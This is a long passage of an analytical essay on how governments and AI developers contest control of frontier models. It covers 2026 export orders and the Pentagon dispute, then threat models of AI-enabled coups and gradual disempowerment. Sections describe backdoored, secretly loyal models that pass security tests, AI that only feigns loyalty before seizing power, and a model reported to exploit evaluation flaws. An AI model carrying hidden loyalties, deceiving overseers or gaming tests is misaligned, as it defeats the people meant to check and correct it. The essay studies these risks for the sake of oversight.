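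Congress reacted only afterwards. The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, promised strong export controls, and Huang testified at two hearings in early December. The criticism came from both parties, but neither party's leaders could stop the reinstatement.

### Developers' choices about access

Developers themselves make some of the most important decisions about access. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed Mythos on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it. When the company launched Mythos 5 in June, it gave access only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. OpenAI similarly gave only vetted security researchers,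 government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its own cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers tried to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic alone had decided whom to invite. In its June announcements, it named no other government as a tester and referred to the rest of the world only as "international partners". Such testing helps a government understand a model's dangers, but does not let it use the model to protect its own networks.

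The 12 June order took that decision away from Anthropic. Its definition of a foreign national included organisations not incorporated in the United States, so on its face it covered the British institute. The letter of 26 June readmitted only the bodies that Commerce had listed in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major US companies and government agencies. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over Mythos access for its partners abroad.

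In less than three months, the choice of who could use Mythos passed from Anthropic to the Commerce Department, and afterwards the two shared it. Anthropic could keep the model from everyone, including its own government, by not releasing it. Commerce could use an export order to stop Anthropic from serving a customer, but not to make it serve one. Foreign governments' access depended on both decisions, which they did not control.

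Anthropic was willing to supply Claude to the Pentagon with two restrictions, but the Pentagon chose to exclude it altogether. One part of the US government was therefore removing Anthropic's models while other parts were helping to test its newest ones.

Reddie expects developers to make more of these choices, because the main risks come from how people use a model, and only the provider can watch its users closely. He worries that this turns companies into gatekeepers for strategic technology even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. This arrangement is hard for governments to avoid, because even if an official draws up a list of approved customers, the developer has to check who they are and notice when one of them tries to break into a power grid.

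### Executive power over single companies

The episodes look quite different if "the government" is split into its parts.

| Episode | Means | Who gave way | What the legislature did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon exclusion | Procurement laws applied to one supplier | Neither side so far | Congress wrote the laws for other purposes |
| Fable 5 halt | Private export-control letter | Anthropic within hours, Commerce after 18 days | Congress had not clearly covered remote access |
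| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Executives who had wanted binding rules | Nothing |
| EU information requests | AI Act | Still open | Parliament and member states wrote the powers for these models |
| Nvidia's chief executive | Public pressure and a security assurance | Nvidia's board | Congress held hearings afterwards |
| Mythos held back in April | Anthropic's own decision | Nobody | Nothing |

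The American state could take a product away from customers worldwide in one evening. Congress showed no comparable power, because the president or a department made the decision in each American case. For the Fable order and the D.C. Circuit ruling, officials found new uses for broad laws about exports and procurement, the main ones passed in 2018, years before any of these models existed.

This matters to the companies because officials can apply such powers to one developer and spare its rivals. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. After the Fable order Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to write down a review process for new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had already set up a framework for voluntary government vetting, but the companies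 disliked its case-by-case operation. (Whether rule by individual executive decision is legitimate is a separate matter from whether companies find it convenient.)

Defenders of executive discretion reply that emergencies leave no time for legislation. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the argument that if officials conclude a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to suspend access first and settle the technical merits later. A wrongful suspension costs money, but officials can reverse it, whereas a successful attack on a bank or hospital network may do permanent damage. The argument is strong when the possible harm is large and the suspension is short. Anthropic itself holds back models for similar reasons.

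The need to act quickly does not justify everything the government did in 2026, however. Officials can act quickly and still give a company their reasons, but Anthropic says the order arrived without specific details of the security concern. The Pentagon dispute began over contract language and a deadline that Hegseth had set himself. His determination cited an urgent national security interest, yet his department allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's software. Replacing software takes time, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction, but it suggests that the department could have heard Anthropic's side first. The D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards as sufficient.

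Congress could decide in advance who may suspend a model in an emergency, on what evidence, for how long and how soon a court must review the decision. Officials could then act just as fast as they would with improvised powers. Rozenshtein argues for a statutory framework of roughly this kind, and the bills now before Congress contain versions of it.

The strongest objection to that proposal is Congress's record. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told AP in September. Until Congress acts, the practical alternative to an improvised order may be no order at all. Someone who thinks a model is about to cause serious harm could reasonably prefer the improvised order and still want a better law.

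### Cases without open conflict

Public confrontations are a poor sample of how governments and companies influence each other. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein made a similar point about lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). When both sides can predict the result, they usually settle to save the cost of a trial. Uncertain cases are therefore more likely to reach a verdict, so plaintiffs' win rate at trial is weak evidence of how strong plaintiffs are in general.

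At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 in June and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. There was no published order to challenge. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Altman said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", and that the company warned such limits "should not become the long-term default". OpenAI complied anyway. A list of court cases and formal orders would leave out this episode, although the government got what it wanted more easily than it did from Anthropic. OpenAI may have complied so readily because it had just seen what happened to Fable.

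Companies' power can be just as hard to see. In July 2025 Trump told an audience that he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia to create more competition. He dropped the idea after aides advised him that it would be very difficult, because rivals could not soon match what the company had spent years developing. The idea ended without an agency case or a bill for lobbyists to defeat, and the public knows about it only because Trump told the story. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that some of the most important power works this way, by keeping an issue from coming up for a decision.

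The direction of the bias depends on the hidden cases. Public conflicts understate the government's power if most of those cases resemble GPT-5.6, because companies then usually do as it asks, and understate the companies' power if most resemble the abandoned break-up. Anthropic is also at the centre of both of the year's largest disputes, and it may be unusually willing to refuse a government's terms. Hegseth's January instruction applied to the department's AI contracts generally, but any company that accepted the new wording left no court record.

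A better sample would cover every frontier model released in a given year, or every large government contract for AI. For each one, researchers would need to find out what officials asked for and what the company changed. But most of the evidence is in private letters, draft contracts and meeting notes that only the agencies and the companies have.

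## How control of a highly capable system could bear on state power

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's Fable 5 order within hours. A developer could defy such an order only if the state could not enforce it, or if enforcing it would do the state too much harm. Whether anyone could gain that much power from an AI system is still mostly a theoretical question. The argument that a company or a president could gain it depends on five conditions.

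For control of a highly capable system to give a small group power over the state, the system must be able to do work on which state functions depend, such as cyber operations, intelligence analysis or administration. Its developer must have a lead that others cannot close in time. The group must be able to direct the system without anyone refusing or finding out, and to turn its advantage into power over institutions. The usual checks must also fail or come too late, including courts, police, rival developers, the company's own staff and whoever controls its chips and electricity.

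A developer would need all five to seize power. A head of government would need less, because they already command soldiers and officials. A developer trying to escape a single law needs only a system that does important work and that the government can't easily replace. People can also lose influence over their institutions without anyone seizing power, which is called gradual disempowerment.

| Outcome | Capability | Lead | Control by a small group | Conversion | Failure of checks |
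|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer seizes power | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A head of government seizes or entrenches power | Needed | Not needed once loyal systems staff the army or administration | Needed | Partly supplied by the office | Needed |
| A developer escapes a law | Needed for some important work | A lead, or anything else that makes replacement costly | Ordinary management is enough | Not needed | Not needed, since officials choose not to enforce |
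| Gradual disempowerment | Needed across many kinds of work | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Checks weaken over time |

The five conditions are probably linked, since a developer with a very capable system and a long lead would find it easier to hide what it was doing and to outpace the courts. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. If instead the capability had an even chance of arriving, and each other condition were then 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all five would hold about 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree on each condition separately can still disagree about the overall risk.

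### The work a system would have to do

The most detailed argument about seizures of power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. An AI-enabled coup is an unlawful seizure or entrenchment of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human cooperation it would otherwise need. The researchers consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and stress that these would be far more capable than the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

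Part of the advantage would come from the number of copies a developer could run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an American employee, so together they might do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

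The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. The low estimate of the AI workforce is a quarter of that number, and the high estimate is 2,500 times as large. Even 5 million expert AI workers would overwhelm human competitors in a single field such as cyber offence, but they wouldn't let a company out-research the rest of the world in every field. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so a million of them would be less useful than a million different experts.

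States depend on physical work too. Forethought assumes that AI-controlled robots will eventually be able to replace soldiers. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but concedes that matching people at every task would take significant technical progress. AI might therefore be good enough for cyber operations years before it could replace infantry, and during that period a developer could threaten a government's networks but would have no troops.

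### What a lead is worth

People measure a lead in AI in months, but a government or a rival cares about how much more capable the leader's system is. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months can mean a larger gap in capability.

In an invented example, a developer is three months ahead when its system becomes good enough to let it do research at four times the normal speed. Its rivals carry on at normal speed and need three months to reach the same point. Meanwhile the leader makes

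3 months × 4 = 12 months

of progress at the old rate. Its lead on the calendar is still three months, because rivals that can now also work at four times the normal speed would need three months to reach its present position. But the gap in capability is as large as a one-year lead used to be.

The result depends heavily on the rivals' speed. If they work at twice the normal speed, perhaps because they can rent an earlier version of the leader's system, they reach the leader's starting point in six weeks, and the leader makes only six months' progress in that time. If they match the leader's speed, the gap stays at three months. In general, the gap is the original lead times the leader's speed, divided by the rivals' speed.

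Davidson thinks the acceleration could be much greater than in this example. In a forecast that Forethought cites, he gives a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is nine times the normal speed. At that pace, a four-month lead would be about as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Under the same forecast, though, slower progress is more likely than not.

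William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would accelerate mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments. A developer might therefore get far ahead at finding software flaws but still need about the usual time to build and test a physical weapon.

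Competition also limits any one developer's lead. Forethought notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so less wealthy groups can often match a frontier system's abilities within a year or two. More than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Forethought still expects the number of frontier developers to shrink, because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. A leading developer could also try to hold back its rivals by buying up chips, sabotaging their training runs or lobbying for restrictions on them on national security grounds.

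Competition between developers protects a country best when rivals are only weeks behind the leading developer, because a lead of a year or two is long if that developer is working at four times the normal speed. Five companies with similar systems can keep each other in check, but a president could buy from all five, so competition protects much better against developers than against a head of government.

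### Systems that outsiders never see

Rivals and regulators can't respond to a lead they don't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, in which a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation.

Stix and colleagues worry that an AI company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing, and could then disrupt democratic institutions either gradually or abruptly. They argue that because AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, the company has a strong reason to use its best system for AI research before selling it. That system helps to build its successor, and the developer that is furthest ahead gains the most. At some point the company may gain more by keeping its newest system to itself than by selling it. The public would then see only older models, while a few people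 inside the company had privileged access to a system that might have fewer safeguards and wider permissions.

Developers also have good reasons to keep selling. Training is expensive, and a company that stopped releasing products would have to persuade investors to fund systems they couldn't see. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use and that there is no public evidence either way on whether companies apply less scrutiny to it, so their argument is mostly about incentives.

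Regulators' lack of information may matter more than any gap in the law. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 American and European legal texts and found that regulators could read "deploy" in most of them as covering internal use. But a regulator can have authority over a system without knowing that it exists. Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell selected government agencies what a new system can do before using it internally, limit who inside the company has access, and set up a board to oversee internal use. This would help a government watch a developer, but it would do little against a head of government who controlled the agencies unless legislators or courts also saw the information.

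### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Even a very capable system is little use for a coup if it or the people who run it refuse to help. Forethought describes three ways a small group could avoid such refusals.

One way to turn control of AI into state power is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. Rulers have always needed other people, who can leak a plan, go on strike or refuse to shoot. AI workers could obey one person instead. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

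Armies know how much the chain of command matters and would probably examine such systems closely. Forethought accepts this and does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It worries that many people would hesitate to trust the safer design, a robot that can refuse illegal orders, because the robot has to judge for itself which orders are illegal, even when a commander insists that they are lawful. A leader who wanted obedient robots could use that hesitation to argue for them.

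A chief executive who has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems could also order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. If defence contractors later used its descendants to design military systems, those systems could pass their security tests and act on that loyalty only when he gave the order.

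Experiments support only parts of this story. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Forethought cites as a proof of concept, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted a simple trigger themselves, and they did not show that a model could stay loyal to one person, judge when to act on that person's behalf and pass the loyalty on to new models.

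Auditors can also sometimes find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model and had no access to its training data or internal workings. An auditor's access therefore makes a big difference, but it might not be enough if a developer's methods for hiding a loyalty were years ahead of the auditor's methods for finding one. This is why Forethought considers a long lead so dangerous.

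The remaining way is exclusive access, which doesn't require the system to have any special loyalty. Many employees of AI companies can now use their company's newest models with few safeguards. Forethought expects developers to restrict this access as models become more dangerous, until perhaps only a few executives or senior officials can use the most powerful capabilities. The restrictions would help keep advanced hacking systems from criminals, but they would also leave fewer people able to notice misuse. The few who still had access could use the system to plant loyalties that others couldn't detect.

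All of this assumes that the group controls its system. Forethought points out that people might stage a coup with AI that only appeared to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, and the AI systems might then take power for themselves.

### From capability to command

Controlling a highly capable AI system doesn't give a chief executive an army or make soldiers obey him, but Forethought describes several ways to gain military force without their obedience. If an army has already deployed autonomous weapons, a leader could give orders to systems that are openly loyal to him, or a developer could use loyalties it had hidden in them. A group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else could hack the weapons, disabling some and using the rest. If the army still consists of people, the group would have to design and build its own force in secret. That would require factories and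 materials, which are much harder to hide than software.

The force might not have to be large. Forethought cites coups in which 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and 10 soldiers took power in Ghana in 1981. Groups this small succeed when other units don't intervene, perhaps because they fear bloodshed or think the plotters have already won. Forethought also lists a coup in Gabon in February 1964, when about 150 soldiers overthrew the president but French troops intervened and restored him within days.

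None of these countries was an established democracy, where soldiers generally stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. A group of 60 there would probably just be arrested. The historical numbers are evidence that a coup needs little force once most of the army has decided to stay out of it, but not that AI could bring about that decision.

A group could use AI to hack military communications and make a coup look certain to succeed. If many officers relied on the same AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could have it advise them all at the same moment to cooperate with the coup. Officers could protect themselves fairly easily by using AI systems from different developers and keeping a way to talk to each other that doesn't depend on any of those systems.

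A developer might also use money to turn control of a highly capable system into state power. Forethought estimates that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour and thinks a similar share of the economy may eventually go to AI labour. One percent of that would be $500 billion a year, more than most governments spend. But a company relies on courts and police to protect its property, and a government can tax it. A very rich developer would have to buy the cooperation of officials, who could refuse or report the offer. Wealth on that scale would make lobbying and election spending much more effective long before it could enable a developer to replace a state.

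### When the small group is the government

Heads of government already have much of what a developer would have to acquire, including lawful command of the armed forces, the right to appoint officials and access to secret information. But they have no guarantee that people will help them break the law.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and he lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Military commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag legislators out and had not obeyed. Machines trained to put the president's orders first might have carried out those orders.

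A president could also use AI to entrench himself without using troops. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, prioritize his directives and check only minimally whether they are legal. Officials resign and the media object, but the courts allow the plan to proceed. He no longer depends on civil servants who might delay an order or tell a journalist about it. The systems can then investigate his opponents more thoroughly than his friends, expand surveillance and take over work at bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission.

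A coup might happen so gradually that no one could say which day it occurred. Elected leaders have weakened democracies this way without AI, by taking over institutions one at a time. This gives opponents more chances to resist than a sudden coup would. But each step can look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and some steps really would improve public services. A reasonable test is whether the system would obey a court order that the president opposed.

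Developers could act as a check on how governments use AI. Forethought recommends that their contracts forbid governments to use AI for a coup or for partisan ends, and argues that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can drop the supplier instead. Contract terms will therefore restrain a president only if the other capable developers insist on similar ones. Such terms also give private executives a say over what an elected government may do, which is a problem if the government's aims are lawful.

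A government might go further and combine all frontier development into one national project. This could reduce racing between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. But Forethought warns that it would leave no independent developer with the skill to audit the project's systems, and no rival system to monitor them. The army and the ministries would depend on one supplier controlled by a few officials. Forethought would avoid such a project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks, and would want legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee any that was built.

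### Police, power supplies and time

States command far more force than companies do. A developer's system runs on chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity, usually from a public grid. Police can arrest the developer's executives, and soldiers can occupy a data centre or cut off its power. A company with data centres abroad might keep some of them running, but the host countries could also use force against it. These powers would probably be decisive against a developer that openly defied its government.

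They could fail if the government did not notice what the developer was doing, if the developer's systems were already working inside the police and army, or if the government depended on the system so heavily that it would not dare to switch it off.

Force does not restrain a head of government who commands it. The power to occupy a data centre protects the public against a rebellious company, but a president could use the same power to take a system away from a company that had refused to help him. In a similar case in April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and he gave the mills back.

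The steel mills case was decided in eight weeks, which was fast enough, but large cases usually take far longer. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and did not win a ruling that the company had broken the law until August 2024. In those nearly four years, a developer working at four times the normal research speed would make about 15 years' worth of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about diplomacy. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

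Some institutions can act quickly, as the order against Fable showed. The executive holds the fastest powers over developers, but the checks on the executive, such as trials, hearings and elections, are mostly slow. Faster AI progress could therefore weaken the restraints on a president more than those on a company.

A developer's employees are another check that AI could weaken. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within days. Employees could use the same power against a chief executive, but they would lose most of it if AI systems could do their jobs.

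Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They warn that there is no agreed measure of either. A widening gap doesn't prove that institutional checks have failed, since they may have started with plenty of margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

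### Dependence and enforceable law

A developer can gain power over law simply by supplying something the government depends on, meaning something the government cannot give up without unacceptable consequences. The developer does not need to plan a coup or hide anything.

Suppose a safety rule is worth 10 to the public, in some common unit, and a developer will withdraw its system if the government enforces the rule. Enforcement is worthwhile if the rule's value is greater than the harm from losing the system. The numbers below are invented.

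| Situation | Value of the rule | Cost of losing the system | Net result of enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries use the system for minor tasks | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Tax collection and cyber defence rely on it | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| A substitute supplier is ready | 10 | 6 | +4 |

The law and the government's legal authority are the same in all three rows. In the middle row, however, a sensible official would not enforce the rule, so the developer would escape it without winning a vote or a court case. The developer might not even have to threaten anyone. If officials can work out the downsides of enforcement for themselves, this is structural power of the kind Lindblom described.

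The developer could also ask for more than one concession, so the danger of dependence extends beyond a single unenforced law. A government that would lose 25 without the system is still better off giving up two rules worth 10 each than losing the system.

The substitute changes the result even if the government never uses it, because it reduces the loss that the developer can impose. But it has to be ready beforehand. A replacement that takes two years to install does little to reduce the harm from losing the system tomorrow. It also has to come from a supplier that accepts the law. Having five developers doesn't help if they all object to the same law and would withdraw over it. A government might then need its own system or a model it can run without the developer's permission.

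The simple comparison probably overstates a developer's power, because a developer that withdrew would lose a large customer and perhaps the trust of others. Even if the government would lose 25 from a withdrawal, enforcing the rule is worthwhile on average when the chance of withdrawal is below 40 percent, because the expected loss is then less than 10, the value of the rule. A government may also enforce a rule when doing so leaves it worse off, to show other companies that threats don't work.

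If it had the legal authority, the government could seize the data centres and keep the model running. But it would also need people who could maintain the model and repair its security flaws, and most of them would work for the developer. Without their help, the seized system would gradually fall behind newer ones. Seizure is therefore a better answer to a developer that threatens to switch off a system immediately than to one that stops improving it.

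The comparison can also mislead because officials and the public stand to lose different things. A minister may care more about the tax system failing just before an election than about a safety rule whose benefits are spread over many years. The government may then fail to enforce the law even where enforcement would be worthwhile for the country.

Dependence can protect a head of government in the same way. Suppose a court finds that the executive is unlawfully using an AI system to watch its opponents, and that the same system pays pensions. Judges may let it keep running if they fear that switching it off would stop the pensions of millions of people. A leader who wanted to protect an unlawful programme would have a reason to run it on the same system as a popular service. Legislators could prevent this by requiring separate systems for surveillance and public services, but they would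 have to act before the two became hard to separate.

### Influence lost without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence an economy or a state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that AI could remove it.

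The process would consist of ordinary decisions. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. AI systems write more of the news and give more of the advice that voters use to judge these changes. The changes reinforce each other, because economic power affects politics and culture, which affect the rules for the economy. Each manager or minister may be acting reasonably, and none has to want the outcome.

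In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify the concentration of power as a "systemic" risk, one that arises from how AI fits into society and that no single actor intends. Responsibility is then spread over so many people that the usual ways of holding someone to account don't work well. For example, if power shifts because thousands of companies bought software, a court has no equivalent of a coup leader to try.

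Oil states are a partial comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) and concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a weaker claim than that oil destroys democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government relies less on taxes, though Norway has always needed its citizens' work.

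Voters would still have the legal right to reverse course, and they might also have AI systems that argued for their interests. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, disempowerment becomes permanent only after society transfers important authority to AI systems, people then lose meaningful influence, and they finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is weak evidence of disempowerment if people can still overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement.

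The hardest step to judge is a government's loss of any realistic way to take back control, because it can keep the legal right to do so after losing the means. A parliament may be entitled to cancel an AI contract for the benefits office, but if the last officials who knew how to run the office without the system have retired, cancelling it would stop the payments. Governments could test for this by having staff run an essential service without the system for a week, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.

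## What current measurements say about each condition

Most published measurements concern what AI models can do, and very few cover what a government could still do without them. The evidence is therefore strongest for capability and weaker for lead, control, conversion and the failure of checks.

### Breaking into a hardened network

The strongest recent evidence of capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to break into and take over Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

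The models could reach the network but had no login details. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier range in which AISI had planted a route. Zero Energy, the harder range, had no planted route, so the models had to do their own security research and build some of their own tools. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

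Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 full attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. These samples are small, and a model with a true success rate of only 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5 percent of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some press reports give a time of about five hours, which is probably for the fastest run. A thousand runs would cost about $168,000, so a developer could afford to attack many networks at once.

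The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human defenders were watching the network, one of Windows' main security features was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, wrote that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

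AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is an important caveat about what criminals could do with the public versions, but it matters much less here because a developer can switch off its own safeguards at any time.

AISI also estimates a cyber "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about half the doubling time it had estimated in November 2025. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times that limit, so horizons measured under the old limit are probably much too low for current models.

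### Research and professional work

A computer can check immediately whether a cyberattack has worked, which makes it easy to train models for such tasks. Much of what a state does is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements of METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, on 20 November. In METR's earlier results, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months.

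Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were still weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like policy work than coding is, though neither tests whether a model could run a ministry.

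Time horizons have also become harder to measure. In June METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software (METR, 2026). METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity.

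Companies' records of their own work are a useful comparison. By November, OpenAI's coding agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

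The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI is far less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. This is good evidence against treating benchmark results as measures of real work, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate would understate the improvement.

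GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on 2 November, covers long professional tasks in 11 fields. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of them, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some scores, so a developer using its own model without filters might do better. SemiAnalysis left out government work because it expects AI's first large revenues to come from more profitable sectors. Cyber operations are therefore the only kind of state work for which any of these tests shows AI close to the required capability.

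### How far apart the developers are

OpenAI had one of the longest clear leads of recent years with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it about a year later on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The top place has since passed repeatedly between companies. That fits Amodei's remark that American developers are only months apart, though he was stressing the downside of his own company's delay, which gave him some reason to describe leads as short.

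The GDPx results support his view, at least for released models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9, GPT-6 Astra 9.6 and Meta's best model 9. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't have much of a lead, because GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when the three fields in which safety filters interfered are excluded. Zero Energy doesn't show who is ahead in cyber operations either, because AISI has so far published results only for OpenAI's models.

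Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit a developer's lead. AISI found that V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. When the lag is short, governments have a substitute that no developer can switch off, but criminals have the same model, and many governments would hesitate to run their defences on Chinese software.

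AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps in cyber capability. According to Fakti.bg, AISI expects that open-weight models comparable to the two Astras may appear in 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a 2027 release would mean a lag of about four to sixteen months.

All these comparisons exclude unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are now too dangerous to release. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Outsiders learned of the discovery because Anthropic announced it, and they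 can't tell how far ahead those models are or whether OpenAI and Google have equivalents.

### Whether AI is stretching a short lead

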